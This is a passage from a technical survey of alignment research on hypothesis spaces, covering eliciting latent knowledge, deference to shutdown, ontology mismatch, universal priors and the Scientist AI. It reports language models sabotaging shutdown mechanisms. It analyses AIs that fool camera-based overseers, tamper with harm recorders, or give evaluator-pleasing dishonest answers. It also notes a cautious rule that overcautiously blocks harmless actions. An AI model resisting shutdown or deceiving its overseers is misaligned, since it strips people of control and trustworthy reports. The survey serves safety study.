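The true reward function may also be missing because none exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values can't be measured against each other, a person has no utility function, so uncertainty about which one they have is the wrong kind of uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how this could weaken deference. A person choosing between two options they can't compare may choose differently on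 different days. A robot that assumes every pair is comparable would interpret this as irrationality and so have a reason to trust the person's veto less.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available inference methods couldn't track the necessary uncertainty in systems powerful enough to be a threat.

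### Deference that doesn't rest on uncertainty

Another response is to make the robot obey shutdown orders whatever it believes about the reward. Benavoli and colleagues give these orders lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward. It proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of problems in which the agent can shut down or can tamper with its own reward.

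With this ordering, a robot that is wrong about the task still has a reason to shut down when told to. But strict priority means that if one plan is even a billionth more likely than another to end in obedience, the robot must prefer it, however much useful work it gives up. To avoid this, the designer would have to decide which differences in likelihood the robot may ignore.

Telling a system that shutdown comes first is not enough either. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence over the user's messages. These models were not solving assistance games, so the experiments don't test the theory, but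 they show that a model may not follow a written priority.

The robot must also recognise a shutdown order and know what would count as evading it. If it confuses shutting down with some other action, as in Carey's example, it may prioritise the wrong one. Carey suggested a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that watches for shutdown orders and overrides the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, even if its prior, reward function and list of actions are all wrong. Carey thought such a system could be described within the assistance-game framework, but did not construct one.

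## Eliciting latent knowledge: two hypothesis spaces and the gap between them

In the off-switch game, the person knows whether the robot's proposed action is good. An overseer who sees only camera footage may not know this, and would then have no reason to veto a harmful plan. If the AI has worked out what will happen off camera, the overseer could ask it, but the answer helps only if it is honest.

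### The guarded diamond

In the diamond example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI controls a vault's sensors and devices. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that follows. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people, and carries it out. The footage may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap, so it contains the information people need to tell whether the diamond is safe.

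The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes they can't follow.

Suppose the AI's model has a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and converts it into one of the human's values. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. In the training scenes that person would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers. After a swap that nobody could detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people label some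 training scenes wrongly, the simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### What can be missing

Training searches a hypothesis space of possible reporters. Suppose the translator has a prior of 0.1 and the simulator a prior of 0.3, where the prior represents how readily training produces each one. Both answer every training question correctly, so the odds are still three to one for the simulator after a million questions. Realizability holds because the translator, an honest reporter, is in the space, but training may not select it. If the reporter's network is too small to compute the translation, the translator isn't in the space.

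The variables of a world model define another hypothesis space, the set of ways the world might be. A person's world model includes a variable for the diamond. If nothing in the AI's model corresponds to a diamond, a reporter has no translation to learn, however large its network or good its training method. This is the extreme case of ontology mismatch. In the example above, the variables also differ, but a simple rule connects them.

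### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. For each proposal, they tried to describe an AI that would defeat it, so their counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually does.

Some proposals improve the training data, for example by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then label the scenes. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. Training would penalize a reporter that simulates these observers, because it would answer wrongly, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

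AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the vault AI may learn useful facts through training much more efficiently than people can through research. People could instead adopt whichever world model best predicts the footage, but that model might have no variable for the diamond, in which case they couldn't label the scenes.

Other proposals leave the data alone and penalise features that a dishonest reporter is likely to have:

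| What the penalty is for | Why it should favour the translator | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The translation gets longer as the AI's model grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training questions may need only easy inferences, which take the simulator little time |
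| Using results that the predictor computes late | The translator can answer once the predictor has represented a theft, but the simulator needs the finished footage | The predictor may work out early that people will notice nothing, and the reporter can then say "safe" at once |
| Inconsistent answers about similar scenes | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | The reporter could coordinate its false answers |

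Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about the penalty on computing time than about their earlier ideas, because they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make it work.

### The impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem of the two reporters into theorems. They describe the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, which includes the agent's answer and its reward. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if the agent's own model gives no other answer a higher probability. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

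P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′

with the probabilities taken from the agent's model. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is always honest in this sense but occasionally untruthful.

Under this definition, the honest answer can depend on how a question is phrased, which is awkward for safety. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal, a 35% chance that a fake is there, and a 25% chance that the pedestal is empty. If someone asks what is on the pedestal, the honest answer is "the diamond", but if they ask whether the diamond is there, it is "no", because the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it isn't. An overseer would need the probabilities, but Friedl and colleagues chose single answers because current language models mostly make plain assertions.

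Their Theorem 4.1 covers a favourable case, in which the agent's observations settle the answer. A capable enough agent then always guesses correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that an agent must have an accurate causal model if it performs almost optimally under every change to its environment.

Ordinary success at a task doesn't show that an agent meets this demanding standard. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of agent on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of them earned high rewards even though their internal predictions were poor only a few steps ahead. With camera images as input, all three mispredicted the cart and pole within 0.6 seconds. These agents don't contradict the theorem, because nobody showed that they could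 cope with every change. But a reporter can't translate knowledge that the world model lacks, and high rewards don't prove that the model has it.

Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that if evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in that training is dishonest, because it gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give. Suppose an AI checks computer code, and the reviewers who reward it overlook a certain kind of bug nine times out of ten. When the AI finds such a bug, it earns the reward 10% of the time if it reports the bug and 90% of the time if it calls the code correct, so the best-performing AI calls the code correct. Random mistakes do less harm, because an honest answer would still earn the reward 90% of the time if the reviewers mislabelled one program in ten at random.

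In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The goals "say what is most probably true" and "say what the evaluator will say" then lead to the same answers in training but different answers later. If the training method does not distinguish between equally capable agents, it may produce one with the second goal.

Indifference means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. The proof depends mainly on this premise. Once we grant that training might produce any agent that does perfectly in training, we only need to show that at least one such agent is dishonest. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a dishonest agent. The paper's abstract says that no method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem also requires indifference. If the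 developers knew that a training algorithm reliably favoured translators, the method would not be indifferent, even if its feedback concerned only behaviour.

One way out is to find a reason to prefer one equally capable agent to another. The penalties in the table are attempts at this, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Their example of a method that isn't indifferent is to keep training until the agent reaches some level of capability. That would not help here, because the translator and the simulator both reach it.

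Better evaluators are another possible solution. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Better instruments could likewise let evaluators directly check answers that they now have to infer, although Friedl and colleagues doubt that everything of interest will ever be observable. Training on harder questions without better evaluators could backfire. If the evaluators make predictable mistakes on those questions, Theorem 5.1 applies, and a dishonest agent becomes the only optimal result rather than just a possible one.

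All these theorems assume that the AI and the humans share the same variables and names for them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model. Their results therefore concern the choice between reporters when an honest one is available. They say the results also apply to systems that don't act, such as the Scientist AI, which offers a partial answer through statements in natural language.

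### Harm that nobody records

Bengio and colleagues give two theories of a harm signal, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded", which are a Bayesian form of the eliciting latent knowledge problem. The second theory resembles the human simulator because it is about what overseers would see. Correct records can't distinguish the two theories, but a cautious rule can still use both.

Suppose "recorded" has a prior of 0.3 and "occurred" a prior of 0.01, and the data rule out all other theories. While the records are correct, the posteriors are about 0.97 and 0.03. The AI then considers disabling the recorder and doing something dangerous. The probability of harm is 0.1% under "recorded" and 90% under "occurred". Averaging over the posterior gives a risk of about 3%. The harm bound is the highest estimate in the credible set, so it is 90% as long as "occurred" is in that set. Computing it doesn't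 require knowing which theory is right.

Bengio and colleagues show that both theories stay in the credible set until the recorder first fails, with probability approaching 1 as the threshold α approaches 0. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the AI could avoid the first act of tampering.

The protection can disappear quickly after a failure. In this example, an empty record after the dangerous action is about ten times as probable under "recorded" as under "occurred". Two unrecorded harms raise the odds to about 3,000 to 1 in favor of "recorded". With α at 0.0004, low enough for the theorem to give 95% confidence here, "occurred" then drops out of the credible set and the bound falls to 0.1%. A sensor that broke by accident would have the same effect.

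The cautious rule can also block harmless actions. Another theory might hold that opening the vault at night does a kind of harm that no sensor ever records. No data could refute this theory, so if its prior is high enough, the rule would permanently forbid opening the vault at night. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. The rule also works only if "occurred" is in the hypothesis space, so the AI's model must contain something that corresponds to what people mean by harm.

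### When the variables do not match

An agent that changes its model of the world can face an ontology mismatch with its own earlier model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states achieve the goal. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings mean the same in both models, but the agent might then manipulate the sensors.

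De Blanc proposed mapping each state of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. A second map goes from old states to new ones. An algorithm adjusts both maps so that translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back gives nearly the same result as predicting directly. KL divergence measures the difference.

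De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the map matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle location mapped to the old second and third locations with probability about one half each. If the agent's goal had been to stand at the second location, standing in the new middle would be worth about half as much as achieving that goal. The old goal doesn't determine whether that is right. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

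Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct translation either. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a translation that fits the data perfectly even though each concept with a Latin name means the opposite of its English counterpart. Comparing the concepts directly reveals the error, and swapping the Latin labels corrects it. The comparison is harder when people can't tell which of the AI's variables correspond to their own.

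Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI will simply use a different physics. They worry more about models whose internal workings people wouldn't recognise as concepts. They suggest that the right correspondence might be obvious once found, but they don't know how people would recognise it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

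- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L), so L accounts for everything the two parts have in common;
- redundancy: L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either part is enough to work out L.

An example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature almost exactly by measuring any sizeable portion of the gas. Once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no information about a distant one.

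Wentworth and Lorell prove that when Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute L from it if and only if L is a natural latent. If L is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each carry the information about it. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice can compute L in both cases only if each part determines L. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

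If people could express their questions in natural latents, an AI that satisfied these assumptions would have the information to answer them. But natural latents don't always exist, and the assumptions may fail in the diamond problem. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are recordings from two cameras. While both cameras work, either recording shows whether the diamond is there. If the AI can fool both cameras, neither recording is enough to tell, so redundancy fails. An AI that understands the cameras better than its overseers do also won't make the same predictions about them. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts often converge even without a guarantee, such as the many human-interpretable concepts found in neural networks.

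Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this approach to models with many hidden variables. It favours models that can describe any group of observations using only the variables relevant to that group, with as little surplus information as possible. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* illustrates this with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A good model has variables for the centre of each cluster and each larger group. If two models are perfect by this standard, each variable in one, together with the broader variables above it, can be computed from its counterpart in the other. Natural latents are the special case with a single shared variable.

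A perfect match requires each observation to determine every variable that contributes to it, which is rare. *Research directions in condensation* sets out weaker conditions under which a few variables in one model determine each variable in the other. This would be enough for a translator, which can combine several of the AI's variables to answer one question. But the main worked example, about rolls of biased dice, is artificial, and the conditions are too strict for some ordinary scenes, such as a tree whose branches are not much smaller than the tree itself. *Condensation and relevance* explains that both theories also start from agreement about some observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, but in the vault the AI might tamper with such readings.

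## Universal hypothesis spaces that try to leave nothing out

A robot with no hypothesis about schools could not learn that a driver was avoiding one. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a hypothesis space that should prevent such omissions because it contains every hypothesis a computer program can express. Limiting the space to programs excludes little if a program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, as the Church–Turing thesis holds. Papers on the Scientist AI also appeal to this thesis.

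### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff gave each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a string of data x is then, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

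This is the universal prior. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next bit, the learner divides M(x followed by that bit) by M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A program that prints 01 forever fits them, and so does one that prints 01 five times and then only ones. If the first program takes 20 bits and the second takes 30, a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit favours the first by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The no-free-lunch theorems require some form of unequal weighting, which this prior bases on program length.

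The main result in favour of this prior has a short proof. Let the truth be a program of K bits, which may also use random numbers. Its contribution to the sum is 2^(−K) × P(x | truth), and no other contribution is negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × P(x | truth)

Taking base-2 logarithms and rearranging gives

log P(x | truth) − log M(x) ≤ K

The left-hand side is the total excess prediction loss, which is how much log-likelihood the learner loses over all the data compared with a predictor that knew the truth from the start. This loss never exceeds K bits, however much data there is. Its average over data generated by the truth is the sum of the KL divergences at each step. Since that sum stays bounded as the number of steps grows, the divergences must shrink towards zero.

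If the truth takes 1,000 bits to write down, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits in total. Over a million binary observations, that averages at most 0.001 bits per observation, so by Pinsker's inequality the learner's probability for the next bit is off by less than 0.02 on average. If the truth involves no chance, each wrong guess loses at least one bit, so the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses ever.

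The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen or how much harm they do. A learner loses only about 10 bits when it gives a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens, so it could make that error a hundred times without exceeding the bound.

This prior is also much worse for harm bounds than for predictions. The prediction loss grows in proportion to K, but the prior probability of the true theory halves with every extra bit. A 1,000-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For 95% confidence, the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues would need an α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and would have to take into account almost every theory that the data had not flatly contradicted.

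Designers who use the universal prior also still have to specify the hypothesis space. They have to choose the programming language and build a predictor that can run. That predictor will be part of the world it predicts, alongside other learners.

### The language is part of the prior

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a translator from one language to another takes 200 bits, a hypothesis's shortest program in the second language is at most about 200 bits longer than in the first, so changing the language changes the limit on prediction loss by at most a constant. When a predictor has enough data, this is a good answer to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary. It is a weaker answer when data are scarce, because any strange hypothesis has a short program in some language.

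Even a small change to the prior can permanently affect how an agent acts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any computable policy, however poor, the prior can be defined in a programming language that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects some reward from it.

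Their construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and a policy, such as always pulling the same lever. They add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, the added environment has a weight of 0.5, and the ordinary prior has a weight of 0.005. While the agent pulls the usual lever, both predict the same data, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the added environment. The expected reward from trying another lever is therefore at most 1/101, just under 0.01. If the usual lever gives more reward than that, the agent never tries another.

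The new mixture is also a universal prior, and it predicts almost as well as the old one, since a weight of 0.005 adds at most 7.6 bits to the total loss. But the agent never collects the data that would correct its fear. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on the same kind of environment to avoid unprecedented catastrophes, so the fear is a defect only when the disaster isn't real.

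If the agent explores, the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent must then try actions it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. One could instead look for a programming language that is a natural choice. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ranking never settles. One could also require a short translator to some reference language, but then one has to choose the reference language. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" of intelligence.

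### The predictor is not in its own space

Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and there is no general method for determining whether a running program will ever print anything more. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but we can't tell how far the approximation is from the true value.

No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable predictor, another program can run it on the data so far and then print whichever bit has the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is wrong at every step. Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence, so it can't be computable, and it lies outside the space of programs it uses as hypotheses.

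The usual reply to the objection that Solomonoff prediction is incomputable is that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this conflicts with the reply that different choices of language lead to the same predictions given enough data, because two approximations need not converge in this way. A designer who has to use an approximation therefore can't count on the data to make the choice of language irrelevant.

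Approximations can also lie outside their own hypothesis spaces. Suppose a predictor considers all programs of exactly 30 bits and lets each run for 1,000 steps per prediction. There are about a billion such programs, so a predictor that simply runs them all needs about a trillion steps, far more than it allows any hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the general problem irreflexivity, meaning that a learner can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. This problem is one motivation for infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of probability distributions.

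A commenter on that essay objects that learning doesn't always require simulating the hypotheses. Suppose a function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits 100 points that are all linked, the answer is 100 in one case and 1 in the other, so the learner can tell which function it is. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and doubts that anyone could specify a learnable space that contains an exact description of the universe.

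### A learner inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a character called Alexei, who resembles AIXI, with one called Emmy, who resembles every real system. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He affects the game only through the controller and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy plays real life. She is part of the world she is trying to predict, and smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

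Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the true universe is not in an embedded agent's hypothesis space, which removes many theoretical guarantees. The universe being larger than the agent doesn't quite prove this, because a short program can generate a world much larger than itself, as a few simple laws might generate ours. Emmy might therefore be able to write down the true hypothesis, but she couldn't run it in enough detail to get the predictions she needs to compute its likelihood. In practice she would have to use simplified models, all of which would be false.

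An embedded agent also needs hypotheses about itself. If it assigns probability zero to taking some action, computing the expected reward given that action requires dividing by zero. Adding a little uncertainty avoids this problem but may give absurd answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left.

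### Other learners of the same power

A Bayesian learner may share its world with other Bayesian learners. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game they are repeating but not each other's strategies. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior meets this condition, the players learn to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using.

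*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the paper's set cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. This set contains the best response to any belief over its strategies. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set. The set of all computable strategies has the same problem because AIXI is not computable. If two AIXIs faced each other, neither's hypothesis space would include the other.

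Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle on whether a given program, which may also query the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

This could create a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is more than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. The reflective oracle instead answers yes or no at random with equal chances, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow any answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query, here one half, so both answers are valid. The trick that defeated every computable predictor therefore doesn't defeat a reflective oracle.

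The new hypothesis space contains every program that can use the oracle. Such a program can compute the average prediction over the whole space, so the space contains the Bayesian predictor itself. It also contains an optimal agent, because the agent can use the oracle to find the better of two actions, and the oracle may answer at random only when they are equally good.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the players must also learn what game they are in. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors can make the second player show heads forever while the first repeats heads, heads, tails. The second player wins only a third of the time and could do better, but its prior leads it to expect a worse result if it changes. The players do approach an equilibrium if they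 use Thompson sampling, in which each picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that neither the 2016 paper's statement of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem nor its proof was fully correct. They supply a solution and extend the oracle to more than two actions and to agents that predict their own behaviour.

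*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent inside its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that produces both the agent's observations and its actions. The paper's version of the oracle answers questions about the universal predictor itself. This approach makes an agent's own choice evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent cooperates because it expects the copy to cooperate if it does. But this reasoning can also strengthen dogmatic fears, because the agent may treat its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

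These results show that it is logically possible for a powerful learner to be in its own hypothesis space, but they don't show how to build such a learner. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an algorithm's successive guesses settle on the right answers, but there is no general way to know when they have settled. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, but more reasonable for one agent predicting itself or perhaps for members of a common culture. The oracle of Meulemans and colleagues also requires every agent to have the same prior and to plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

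The theory is even further from present systems. Its agent updates exactly on a single unbroken history, whereas developers train neural networks by adjusting their weights on batches of data. Meulemans and colleagues say that training networks to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior remains an open problem.

### Is the universal prior malign?

A space that contains every computable hypothesis also contains simulated universes, some of which might have inhabitants. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could manipulate the predictions of anyone who used the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) expands the argument, which depends on these premises:

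1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. The prior counts only a program's length, so a simulation that runs for an enormous time carries no penalty.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realise that predictors there may use the universal prior for important decisions.
3. They can work out which parts of their own universe a short program would read as its output, and control what appears there.
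4. They have the computing power to predict our observations, so they output correct predictions and their program survives the evidence.
5. Their program is short enough, compared with the honest one, to hold much of the posterior.
6. At a moment that matters to them, they output a false prediction that leads us to do what they want.

There is an argument for the fifth premise, though it may seem the least likely because the honest program needs no scheming civilisation. The honest program must describe the laws of our universe and also pick out the data that the predictor receives, for example from one particular camera. The beings can concentrate on data that inform important decisions, which may leave them fewer possibilities to choose from.

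Suppose the laws take 500 bits in either universe, and the honest program needs another 300 to pick out the camera. If the beings' program needs only 250 more bits to specify its output and the choice of camera, it is 50 bits shorter. Until the beings deceive us, the odds in its favour are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, to one. One confident false prediction would lose about 50 bits, which is within the 800-bit limit on prediction loss.

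*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes the Scientist AI, replies that hidden goals make a theory longer, which lowers its prior, and that any effort put into scheming reduces accuracy. This works against a theory to which somebody has added an agent, but it doesn't answer Christiano's argument, in which the beings evolve under simple laws, as people did, and predict accurately on purpose. The reply is more convincing for the Scientist AI itself, whose theories are networks of causes and effects, each with few direct links, but restricting theories to this form amounts to leaving most programs out of the space.

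Different civilisations might also want us to make different false predictions, and some might want us to make true ones. Their influence could partly cancel, though nobody knows what the net effect would be. And since nobody can compute the universal prior, the beings may have no one to deceive. A practical approximation would limit running time, which would exclude programs that simulate entire civilisations. It would also exclude an exact simulation of our own universe, leaving only rougher models, and the argument doesn't show which of those would get more weight.

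Cole Wyeth, first author on the 2025 grain of truth paper, came to take the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) because the universal prior does not account for embeddedness. It gives no extra weight to universes in which a computer is running the predictor, although any real predictor is in such a universe. If the prior accounted for this, the honest program might need fewer bits to pick out the camera. In the example, saving 100 bits would put it 50 bits ahead instead of 50 behind. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

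By contrast, David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the case for malignity depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument could replace it. If so, changing the prior may not solve the problem, because any learner that takes seriously the possibility that somebody is simulating its observations could face it too.

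The dispute is unsettled. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of essays last edited in February 2026, includes Charlie Steiner's 2022 reply that the prior is malign but this is "not a big deal". The premises about what distant civilisations would want and could compute are the hardest to test. The fifth premise is a claim about program lengths, which somebody could in principle prove or refute for a particular programming language.

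A cautious rule could give some protection even if the premises are true. Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner acts only as far as every model in its credible set allows, so a deceptive model can't force an action that the true model would rule out, as long as the true model is in the set. But if the true model is 50 bits longer than the deceptive one, α must be below about one in a quadrillion to keep the true model in the set, and the learner would then query the demonstrator far more often.

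## Natural language and language models as sources of hypotheses

The universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, but it can't be computed. A more practical way to get a broad hypothesis space is to have a language model suggest hypotheses in ordinary language, which can express almost any idea. But a hypothesis that the learner's language can express may still have too little prior weight to matter, and even one with plenty of weight doesn't help if the learner never considers it.

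Suppose a chemical plant leaks on about one day in 100. One hypothesis is that leaks happen at random at that rate. Another is that a valve leaks whenever a certain additive reaches a certain temperature, and this correctly predicts which days have leaks and which don't. If the valve hypothesis takes 60 more bits to write down, a prior that halves with each bit makes it about a quintillion times less probable than the random hypothesis at the start. Each leak, together with the dry days before it, adds about 8 bits of evidence for the valve hypothesis, so it becomes the more probable of the two at the eighth leak. A learner that considers only the hypotheses somebody proposes might still not have found it after 800 leaks.

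### Statements as variables

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that answers questions with probabilities and is meant to have no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues build its hypothesis space from a countable set of statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Each statement names a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The set can include "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" but not "Hello!", which is neither true nor false. It can also include the statement that Yoshua said "Hello!"

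Before training, a process called contextualization records direct measurements, results of computations and proofs as facts. It records nearly everything else as a claim somebody made, with the source and date. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data contain only the fact that the website made this claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate variable, and the system has to estimate its probability.

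Each hypothesis is a causal model. For every variable, it gives a finite number of other variables as causes and a rule for computing the variable from these causes and random noise. There are too many variables to list every rule, so the model is a computer program that takes a variable and returns its rule. Every model must have a positive prior probability, and the researchers suggest a prior that favours short descriptions.

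The design states realizability as an explicit requirement: at least one causal model in the space must be correct. A model W is correct if

P₀(· | W) = P\*(·)

where P₀ is the prior and P\* is the true distribution. In other words, once we assume W, the prior must give every event its true probability. This includes events about which statements end up in the data.

Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out how general the language is. Causal models can use text, mathematics and code of any length, so, given the Church–Turing thesis, "every known scientific model would be expressible in this way". This is a good reason to think the space is broad, but known scientific models are approximations, so being able to express them doesn't meet the requirement for a model that is exactly right.

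The design also narrows the hypothesis space by requiring every variable about the future to follow the same rule as some variable about the past. The researchers justify this by saying that causal laws don't change over time. The assumption is plausible for physics, but it is harder to check for a statement about a machine that nobody has built yet, because somebody would have to find the past variable that shares its rule.

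In 2024 Bengio wrote about a lower standard, the best hypothesis a human could conceive. A space of natural-language statements meets it almost automatically, since people can usually put what they conceive into words. But the best human hypothesis may still be false, and it could then underestimate harm, as the closest theory of the chemical plant did.

### What the Explainer proposes

Nobody can compute the posterior over so many statements exactly, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate it. The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the help of intermediate statements. In the second case, another trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that seem relevant. The Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities:

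P(harm) ≈ average of P(harm | z), over sampled truth values z of the proposed statements

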